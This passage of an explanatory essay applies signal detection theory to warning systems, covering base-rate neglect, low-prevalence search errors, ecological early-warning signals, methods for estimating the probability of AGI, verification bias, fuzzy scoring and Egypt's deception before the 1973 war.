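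If the costs are known, the false alarm ratio can sometimes show that a system does more harm than good. Alerts do more good than harm if the odds that an alert is true exceed the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss, which here is 1 to 49. At a base rate of 0.1%, the company's original criterion gives odds of 19 to 999, or about 1 to 53, so the company would do better to scrap the test than to keep that criterion. Raising the criterion to the value in the last row would make the test worthwhile again, although 87% of its alerts would still be false. These calculations assume that every false alarm has the same cost, and they would understate that cost if people stopped listening after the first few.

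### How people respond to rarity

People often ignore the base rate, a mistake psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. McClelland cites many studies that demonstrate it, including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's from 1973 and Maya Bar-Hillel's from 1980. Someone who makes this mistake might hear that 95% of drug users test positive and conclude that 95% of people who test positive use drugs. Axelsson describes a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which surprised Axelsson.

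Base-rate neglect makes people trust alerts too much, but people who have to find a rare target themselves often miss it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target. Misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. Wolfe's group later found the same pattern in a simulated search for guns and knives in luggage. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

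*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examined millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because players had less practice with the rarest items, or because those items were harder to recognise.

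The extra misses seem to come from a higher criterion, not from lower sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%) from 29 publications. Rarity shifted the criterion towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on d′. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data, so the true shift may be smaller, though its direction is hardly in doubt.

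A higher criterion can be reasonable when the event is rare, because the formula for the best criterion also sets a higher one. A searcher with a d′ of 3 who used the best criterion for minimizing total errors, counting misses and false alarms equally, would miss 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 51% at 1% prevalence. The shift becomes dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a bomb in a suitcase.

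Boredom may be part of the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls through 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked whether the person's mind had wandered. Those whose minds had wandered made more errors of both kinds, and once the statistical models included mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions. Dewis and colleagues still think prevalence has some direct effect. Their caution is sensible because the experiment could not assign people to daydream and relied on their own reports. If boredom is a major cause, a warning staff needs shorter shifts as well as a better criterion.

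### When rare threats make people see more of them

Other experiments have found the opposite response to rarity. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For about half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The others, who saw a constant mix, did not change their judgments.

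Six more studies tested whether the effect held under other conditions. It occurred even when participants were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and whether the change was gradual or sudden. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed. In another study, the experimenters told some students to be consistent and also offered some of those a chance at a $10 bonus. Both groups still widened their idea of blue, though the students offered the bonus did so less than those given no instructions.

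The last two studies used more complicated categories. When threatening faces became rare, students in a group of 48 started to see neutral faces as threats. When unethical research proposals fell from a third of all proposals to about 4%, students in a group of 84 started to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have approved before. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin, female bodies* (Dolan, 2022) reported that later work extended the effect to judgments of women's body size. A warning staff could easily make the same mistake with a category such as "provocative exercise". After some calm years, it might report as many provocations as ever because it had begun to count milder ones.

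Feedback explains much of the contradiction between the two sets of experiments. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 51 people judged dots both with and without feedback, as the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People became less willing to say "blue" when they were told after every dot whether they were right, and more willing when they weren't told. Their sensitivity barely changed in either condition.

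Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "no" more often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback notice that most of their errors are now false alarms, so they become stricter. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that the category did not widen among people who had done the feedback condition first.

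Rarity seems to widen people's categories less dependably than it makes them miss targets. In several recent studies that Caruso and colleagues review, including searches for road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the bias towards answering "absent" without reliably producing the opposite bias. Warning analysts meet some of the conditions for widening, since they use elastic categories and rarely get prompt feedback. But the feedback they do get comes mostly from inquiries into misses. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer, even though cancers were rare.

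One possible remedy is to mix cases with known answers into the normal workload and tell people immediately how they did, as Lyu and colleagues propose for medical imaging. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested a version of this with letter searches. The planted targets reduced misses, but the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter was planted. Practising on simulated invasions might therefore not make analysts better at spotting a coup.

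## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

Drug use, break-ins and even invasions happen often enough to be counted. But some of the changes that governments most want warning of, such as the arrival of AI that can do any office job, have never happened. For these, history gives a false alarm rate but no base rate or hit rate.

### What quiet periods can measure

An indicator that has fired in 3 of 60 quiet months has a false alarm rate of about 5%. If it has never fired in *n* independent checks during quiet periods, its false alarm rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300 checks without an alarm suggest a rate below 1%. Both figures assume that no transition was under way during the periods counted as quiet. If a slow one had already begun, some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct early warnings.

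The false alarm rate limits how much an alert can raise the probability of an event. Because the hit rate cannot exceed 100%, an alert from an indicator with a 5% false alarm rate has a likelihood ratio of at most 20. At a base rate of 1%, that alert cannot raise the probability above 17%. Months without the event provide evidence about the false alarm rate but not the hit rate, so they set no lower limit on the likelihood ratio. If the indicator would fire before only 5% of such events, its alerts would not change the probability at all, and observing more months without the event would not reveal this.

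### Borrowing a hit rate from past collapses

Ecologists have tried to estimate the missing hit rate from similar transitions. As a lake or fishery nears a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Its fluctuations then grow larger (rising variance), and each measurement becomes more like the one before (rising autocorrelation). Researchers have found both patterns in records of past collapses and proposed using them to warn of future collapses.

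Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, used ROC curves to test rising variance as a warning sign. They used three records: a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment, water fleas that experimenters had pushed towards collapse, and an Antarctic ice core covering the approach to an ancient glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point, and simulated 500 new records from each model. This gave them 500 noise cases and 500 signal cases from a single historical event. They compared the variance trend with a likelihood method, which measures how much better the tipping-point model fits a record than the stable model.

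| Record | Hit rate at 5% false alarms: variance | Hit rate at 5% false alarms: likelihood | False alarm rate at 90% hits: variance | False alarm rate at 90% hits: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Rising variance was hardly better than guessing for the water fleas and the ice core. The likelihood method did much better at a low false alarm rate. But the simulated cases came from the same two models that the method compares, which Boettiger and Hastings call a best case. The method could have a much lower hit rate on a real system that fits neither model.

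In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), the same researchers showed why past collapses can make an indicator look better than it is. The title refers to a California case in which a prosecutor argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968 because that figure is not the chance that someone who matches is innocent.

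Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in an unchanging environment, where no tipping point was approaching. Random births and deaths still occasionally carried a population below the level it needed to survive. In many of the 266 such collapses they examined, variance or autocorrelation had risen beforehand, as if conditions were deteriorating. A population can cross the threshold by chance only through a quick run of bad luck, and that run itself produces the rise.

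These alarms don't count as hits, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse when the alarm was raised. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up, found that unusually large swings produce the same rise in variance whether or not a collapse follows. Studying only collapses leaves out the swings that ended in recovery, which are the false alarms. The likelihood method detected no deterioration in any of the 266 cases, although Boettiger and Hastings don't claim that it is immune to the bias.

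The ecologists recommend experiments with many copies of a system, so that researchers also see the ones that survive. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) applied a similar standard to honey bees. It tested whether the signal separated colonies that later collapsed from colonies that survived, and concluded that the signal did not give actionable warning. A warning staff that bases its indicators only on past wars or breakthroughs has the same problem as ecologists who study only systems that collapsed.

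### Counting similar cases

One source for the missing base rate is a *reference class*, a group of past cases that resemble the new one. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses several reference classes to estimate when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

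Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. For ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, Davidson suggested a yearly chance of 1 in 300 on a conservative reading and 1 in 50 on an optimistic one. If these chances stayed constant, the probability of success within ten years would be 6% for the conjectures and 3% (conservative) or 18% (optimistic) for the technologies.

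Davidson thought the technologies were the most relevant class, but the evidence for it was a list of 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that never succeeded, so it has the same bias as a collection of collapsed populations. The conservative figure is meant to allow for this. The data on the conjectures are better, but solving one may have little in common with building AGI.

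### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* needs no similar cases. As Zabell (1989) sets it out, the rule assumes that trials are independent, that each has the same unknown probability of success, and that every value of that probability is equally likely beforehand. After *r* successes in *m* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2). After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next *t* trials is

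*t* / (*n* + *t* + 1)

AI research began as a field in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Treating each year as a trial gives a chance of 16/81, or about 20%, that AGI would arrive by the end of 2036.

That answer depends heavily on when the count starts. Davidson got 7% by starting in 1800, with the industrial revolution, and 43% by starting in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Defining a trial by some measure of research effort, instead of as a year, produced answers from 14% to 71%.

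Even the choice between years and decades can change the estimate. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) consider a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If the decade is one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3. If each year is a trial, it is 10/21, or 48%. They recommend replacing the formula with *t*/(*T* + *t*), where *T* is the length of the quiet period and *t* is the length of the forecast period. This gives 50% whatever the unit of time. The new formula still gives 20% for AGI, because the unit of time hardly matters when the record is long. It doesn't determine when the record should start, or whether to count years or researchers.

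Laplace's rule also implies, absurdly, that AI researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. And it makes the event certain to happen eventually. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes a variant, proposed by the biologist, that leaves some probability that the event will never happen.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy was to replace the initial 50% with a lower *first-trial probability*, 1/*N*, and to choose *N* with the help of reference classes. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next *t* trials after *n* failures becomes

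*t* / (*N* + *n* + *t* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. Davidson's preferred *N* of 300 gives a 4.2% chance (16/379) of AGI by 2036, compared with 8.9% for an *N* of 100 and 1.5% for an *N* of 1,000.

With an *N* of 300, the start date matters much less, and moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so someone who expected to wait centuries should learn little from them. Likewise, an event's absence so far is weak reassurance if nobody expected it to have happened yet.

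Research effort grows quickly, so counting trials by effort instead of by year puts more of them in the near future. Davidson's central estimate was 8% when counting researchers' work and 15% when counting computing power. Combining the approaches, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, gave 8% overall. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

A reader quoted in *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials needn't be real, because the formula also describes a spread of beliefs about how much effort AGI will take. An *N* of 300, for example, means a 50% chance of success within 299 years. This answers the objection to the word "trial", but *N* remains a guess, and Davidson calls all the arguments for particular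 values fairly weak.

By design, the method excludes evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. Rerunning the simplest version at the end of 2026 with an *N* of 300 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the following ten years. Evidence of recent progress would need a combined likelihood ratio of 37 to raise that to 50%.

### Models of how the event would happen

A structural model uses evidence of progress directly, by estimating what the event requires and how fast the world is approaching that point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI needs up to 100 million times today's computing power, and that each of the eight tenfold increases in that range is equally likely to be the one that suffices. If computing power grows tenfold every two years, it will complete five of the eight increases in ten years, so the chance of AGI by then is 63%. If each tenfold increase takes four years instead,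 the chance is 31%.

Real models have many more inputs but share the same weakness. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a model from the research group Epoch, with its default settings, gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median date of 2036. Those settings extrapolated past trends and did not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model estimates when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, based on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Measurements of task length can be precise, but no company has reached that point yet, so nobody can check which task length corresponds to it.

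### Asking forecasters

The remaining option is to ask people who have studied the question. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) about AGI (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

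The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance of it by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Ege Erdil, who helped devise the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, discussed shorter timescales with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as around 20%, while Erdil himself said 10–20% over three years. The head of the Alignment Research Center was more worried when Patel interviewed him eleven days earlier in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

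| Forecaster | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's median expert | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2039 | about 20% |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | before 2029 | about 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | before 2029 | over 50% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | November 2027 | about 33% |

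These numbers cannot simply be averaged, because they are for different events. The panel and Erdil both give about 20%, but the panel's figure is for wide agreement that AI can do office work at a tolerable price, while Erdil's is for a sudden acceleration in AI research. Christiano's forecast also assumes that nobody slows down. A warning staff has to define the event it is watching for before it can use any of these forecasts as a base rate.

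Medians also hide disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the panel, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Question wording also causes problems. For the AGI question, panellists predict what other panellists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will be true. The institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out that it had misinterpreted an earlier question about other panellists' judgments.

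Forecasters have a short track record on first-ever events, and some of it is poor. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and domain experts an 8.6% chance, of the gold-level result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, though a single result in mathematics is weak evidence about their forecasts of AGI.

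### Does a one-off event have a probability?

A frequentist, who defines probability as the share of similar cases in which something happens, would object to most of these estimates. The first AGI belongs to many classes of event, each with its own frequency, and the definition does not identify the right one. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and many consider it a decisive objection to frequentism.

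Subjectivists treat probability as a degree of belief, which people can have about a one-off event and reveal through the bets they would accept. On this view, it makes sense to ask how probable such an event is, but the definition doesn't settle the answer. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that subjectivists face their own version of the reference class problem. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues similarly that doctors who regard a patient's risk as a degree of belief must still decide which facts should determine it. Large numbers of predictions make the problem easier, according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, but statistics alone cannot solve it for an individual case.

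Others do not assign a single probability. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that we cannot put a number on the probability of every argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Modern supporters of *imprecise probability* represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities with a lowest and a highest value. *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a group of avatars, which one can picture as a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion.

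The philosopher Adam Elga objects that someone who gives a range of probabilities may refuse a guaranteed profit. Suppose the person puts an event's probability anywhere from 10% to 80%. One bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Another wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value at one end of the range, so someone who accepts only bets with a positive expected value throughout the range will reject both.

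Estimates run from 1% to 18% within Davidson's report alone, so a range is the most honest summary a warning staff can give. But any criterion the staff adopts will imply a single base rate, just as a false alarm limit does.

### Choosing a criterion when only a range is defensible

As an illustration, suppose every base rate from 1% to 20% is defensible and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The staff should then warn when the probability of the event exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. The staff's indicator has a measured false alarm rate of 2%, but its hit rate could be anything from 30% to 90%.

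| Probability of the event | If the base rate is 1% | If the base rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| After an alert | 13% to 31% | 79% to 92% |
| After silence | 0.1% to 0.7% | 2.5% to 15% |

An alert justifies a warning at every defensible base rate and hit rate, so the staff needn't agree on either rate first. Even at the lowest of those hit rates, the warning is worthwhile if the base rate exceeds 1 in 301. Officials may find it much easier to agree that the event's probability is above that threshold than to agree on the probability itself.

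The absence of a signal does not settle whether to warn. If the base rate is 20% and the indicator would miss most events, the staff should still warn. It also makes sense to take small precautions, which are justified at a lower probability, and to look for an indicator with a better hit rate.

If the evidence is graded, the staff must choose one criterion for the whole range. One way is to minimise the largest *regret*, the extra cost of a criterion compared with the best one for the true base rate. Regret is always greatest at one end of the range, so only the ends need checking. With a d′ of 2 and a false alarm costing one unit, the average costs per 1,000 cases, rounded to the nearest five, are:

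| Criterion best for a base rate of | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Cost if the true base rate is 1% | Cost if it is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 3.6% | 120 | 1,710 | 1,230 |
| 7.6% | 89% | 23% | 245 | 605 | 125 |
| 20% | 96% | 42% | 425 | 480 | 305 |

Waiting until a warning is justified even at the lowest base rate is by far the riskiest policy here, because misses are so harmful. Within the range, the minimax rule gives the 20% criterion. The compromise at 7.6% provides a little less protection if the event is likely, but produces far fewer false alarms if it isn't.

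Nobody can measure d′ for an event that has never happened, so the staff should repeat the calculation assuming a lower d′. If d′ is 1, the compromise base rate changes only slightly, to 7.2%, but the false alarm rate doubles to 47% and the largest regret rises to about 315.

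## Deciding whether a warning was right

The rates discussed so far all depend on sorting past cases into hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. This is usually easy for an invasion, but for a coup, a secret weapons programme or an attack that never came, two honest scorers can classify the same history differently.

### What to settle in advance

Suppose that on 1 March an analyst warns that a country's army will try to overthrow its president, while a colleague sees no danger. Officers storm the palace on 20 August. If the forecasts covered 3 months, the analyst's warning was a false alarm and the colleague was right. If they covered 12 months, the warning was a hit and the colleague's forecast was a miss.

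The time window also changes the number of cases. If the analyst never repeated the warning, scoring by the quarter gives one false alarm (March to May), one miss (June to August) and two correct silences, while scoring by the year gives a single hit. Longer windows make guessing look better. If the chance of a coup is 2% a quarter, it is about 8% a year, so a warning issued at random is nearly four times as likely to come true. The staff should choose a window that suits the decision, such as the length of time an embassy can stay on alert, and stick to it.

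The event needs an equally firm definition, one that settles whether a failed coup counts, or a president's resignation after a visit from the generals. Tetlock and Mellers's *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* recommends the "clairvoyance test", which a forecast passes if a clairvoyant could say whether it will come true without asking what it means. The paper's invented example of a typical forecast that fails is that North Korea's new leaders will probably try to establish their credibility early, since "that is when the risk of a coup will peak". That forecast would fit a coup or years of calm equally well. "Soldiers will try to seize the presidential palace by 31 May" comes much closer to passing.

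Scorers must also decide what counts as one opportunity to warn. Suppose a staff reviews 40 shaky countries every quarter and raises 8 false alarms in 160 quiet cases, a rate of 5%. If it adds 120 stable countries that nobody worries about, the rate falls to 1.25% with no gain in skill. (American tornado records have the opposite problem, because nobody counts the quiet cases.)

Finally, someone has to judge the outcome, preferably without knowing who made which forecast. Even good judges need clear forecasts, as the ambiguous outcomes in the Canadian study showed. Tetlock and Mellers also propose that rival camps agree beforehand on what would change their minds. Analysts who think China is expansionist and analysts who think it is defensive can both fit almost any event to their view afterwards. If each camp first predicts how the Chinese navy will behave in the South China Sea, a camp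 that predicts wrongly has to lower its confidence, say from 90% to 75%.

### Warnings that prevent the event

When a government believes a warning, it may prevent the event. If coup plotters learn that the president knows their names, they may stay in barracks, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers call such warnings *self-negating prophecies*. They argue, for example, that the 9/11 attacks would not have happened if someone in an intelligence agency had possessed actionable data.

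Prevention can badly distort a record. The invented analyst A had 16 hits, 4 misses and 48 false alarms. Suppose the defenders' response to A's warnings had led 8 of the 16 attackers to give up. A's apparent hit rate would fall from 80% to 67%, the false alarm ratio would rise from 75% to 88%, and d′ would fall from 2.1 to 1.6. If all 16 had given up, A's apparent hit rate would be zero.

But anyone can excuse a false alarm by claiming to have prevented the event, so scorers need evidence that the event was coming. The best evidence is usually what investigators seize from the plotters. In August 2006, British police arrested men they suspected of planning to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. The police found bomb-making chemicals, suicide videos and details of flights. Even so, the first jury convicted three men of conspiracy to murder but could not agree on whether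 they had planned to attack aircraft. A second jury convicted the same three of the aircraft plot in 2009. That warning should not be scored as a false alarm just because no plane exploded.

An adversary's archives can settle other cases, though often decades later. Most Israeli records of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war were still closed to researchers when CIA (2012) released its own collection on the war. A plan found in an archive is weak evidence by itself, because armies prepare for many wars they never intend to start, but a dated order is much stronger evidence.

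Without documents, a scorer can compare warnings that governments acted on with similar ones they ignored. If coups follow 30% of the ignored warnings and 10% of those acted on, action seems to have prevented about 20 coups per 100 warnings acted on, although the scorer can't tell which 20. The true number is higher if governments act mainly on the most alarming warnings, and lower if the governments that act are also harder to overthrow. A scorer who can't resolve this should calculate the rates twice, counting the disputed cases first as hits and then as false alarms.

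### Looking harder after an alarm

A government sends inspectors or redirects satellites when its analysts report a secret weapons programme, but few people check when they report nothing. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion *verification bias*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies of medical tests.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients who have a cancer scan. Doctors then take biopsies from most of those with abnormal scans but only a tenth of the others:

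| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a hit rate of 91%. It wrongly flagged 25 of the 60 healthy patients, a false alarm rate of 42%. Both rates are overestimates, because the doctors did not biopsy most of the patients with normal scans.

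The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that the unchecked patients in each row resemble the checked ones. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 patients in that row have it. One-eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan did, which implies 50 cancers among the 400. If *a* is the share of checked alarms that proved real and *b* the share of checked silences that did,

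corrected hit rate = (alarms × *a*) / (alarms × *a* + silences × *b*)

This gives 67 out of 117, or 57%. The corrected false alarm rate is 33 out of 383, or 9%.

Both pairs of rates imply a d′ of about 1.5. In this example, selective checking hardly changes the scan's apparent sensitivity but makes its criterion look much too loose. A warning staff with the uncorrected rates might be told to raise fewer alarms, even though it is missing more than 40% of real events.

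When checkers find few misses, each one can change the corrected hit rate a lot. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected rate would be 77%, compared with 87% for one cancer and 100% for none. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10% of the results. The true AUC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected values fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of about 100 people could have been as precise if it had checked everyone.

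Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* that the method also assumes the decision to check depends only on the test result and other recorded information. In the prostate cancer study they analysed, only one of the 221 men who tested negative on all three screening tests had a biopsy, and he had it because software had detected something on his scan. Day and colleagues repeat the usual advice to check a random sample of people with negative results.

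Each year, a warning staff could do the same by randomly choosing some of the countries it gave no warning about and investigating them as thoroughly as those it did warn about. Otherwise, governments will investigate such countries mostly when something suspicious turns up. The countries they investigate will then have more real events than the ones they don't, and the correction will make the staff look worse than it is. This matters little for invasions, because nobody overlooks them.

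### Events that come late or only in part

Some outcomes fit a forecast only partly. A predicted coup may come a week after the forecast period ends, or troops may mutiny but never march on the capital. Yes-or-no scoring must treat the late coup the same as no coup.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock let a case be partly signal and partly noise in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (2000). In their example, air traffic control rules define a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles of each other, but controllers also worry about aircraft slightly further apart. They assigned a signal value of 1 to a collision, 0.9 to a separation of 5 miles, 0.87 to 6 miles and 0.5 to 10 miles.

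Each case has a signal value *s* and a response value *r*, which measures how strongly the observer warned. The case is then divided among the four outcomes:

- hit = the smaller of *s* and *r*
- miss = *s* − *r*, or 0 if that is negative
- false alarm = *r* − *s*, or 0 if that is negative
- correct silence = the smaller of 1 − *s* and 1 − *r*

The four shares add up to 1. The hit rate is the sum of the hit shares divided by the sum of *s*, and the false alarm rate is the sum of the false alarm shares divided by the sum of 1 − *s*. With invented values for five coup forecasts:

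| Outcome | *s* | *r* | Hit | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup within the window | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Coup a month late | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mutiny that fizzled out | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The fuzzy hit rate is 1.6/2.1, or 76%, and the false alarm rate is 0.7/2.9, or 24%. The usual formula gives a d′ of 1.4. With ordinary scoring and an alarm threshold of 0.5, the results would depend on the definition of a coup. A strict definition gives one hit out of one and one false alarm in four quiet cases. A loose definition that includes the late coup and the mutiny gives two hits out of three and no false alarms.

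The method's developers acknowledge several weaknesses. Somebody has to decide that a coup a month late gets an *s* of 0.6. Parasuraman and colleagues concede that such choices can be subjective, but reply that ordinary cutoffs are often arbitrary too. The method also penalises people who can only answer yes or no. If *s* is 0.6, even the better answer, "yes", counts as 0.4 of a false alarm.

Szalma and Hancock (2013), in *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*, tested the method by having people judge how long a square stayed on a screen. The results generally fitted normal curves, but not always curves of equal width. With graded answers, the fuzzy analysis usually gave higher estimates of sensitivity than the ordinary one. With yes-or-no answers, it gave lower estimates for both people they could compare. Szalma and Hancock count the higher estimates in the method's favour,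 but a higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

A more serious problem for warning is that *r* may be the probability of an event, while *s* is the degree to which it occurs. The miss and false alarm shares add up to the gap between *s* and *r*. An analyst who sees a 70% chance of a coup, which will either happen fully or not at all, can therefore expect a total error of 0.42 by reporting 70% but only 0.30 by reporting 100%. Judging analysts by this total would reward exaggeration, which the Brier score doesn't do.

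Parasuraman and colleagues also suggest the simpler approach of running the ordinary analysis several times with different cutoffs for what counts as a signal. A warning staff could write a strict and a loose definition of a coup in advance and score every forecast against both.

### When the enemy shapes the evidence

An adversary can reduce a warning system's d′ by making preparations for war look routine, or by staging alarming activity in peacetime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that troops visibly mass at a border before 90% of attacks and in 2% of quiet weeks:

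| The enemy's conduct | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 90% | 2% | 3.3 | 45 |
| Hides more of its preparations | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 25 |
| Holds frequent exercises | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Both | 50% | 20% | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Hiding and exercising reduce d′ by about the same amount. Hiding causes more misses, but an alarm is still strong evidence. Exercises, by contrast, don't change the hit rate but make each alarm much weaker evidence, so officials have good reason to discount it.

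Egypt used exercises in this way before it and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* dates the first discussion of Egypt's deception plan to a meeting on 1 July 1972, where President Anwar Sadat stressed that Egypt must seem to have no intention of going to war. An article excerpted on Hypothesis, a website for annotating texts, reports that the Egyptian press announced that an exercise called Tahrir 41 would take place on the Suez Canal from 1 to 7 October.

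By 5 October, large convoys had been arriving at the canal for a week and Egyptian troops were preparing places to launch rubber boats, according to The Forward's *In the trenches panic and disillusionment*. Israeli military intelligence attributed this to an exercise. The CIA's Middle East expert also thought Egypt was holding an exercise, as it had in the previous two years, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. The American agencies said in their joint watch report of 4 October that they did not expect war. The earlier exercises had made massed troops at the canal look normal.

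Deception explains only part of the failure. According to the article on Hypothesis, 850 tanks stood in forward positions on the Golan front, opposite Syria, compared with 250 during a war scare that May, and an exercise in Egypt could not account for them. With the benefit of hindsight, an American post-mortem in December 1973 called the evidence plentiful and ominous and the agencies' conclusions "starkly" wrong.

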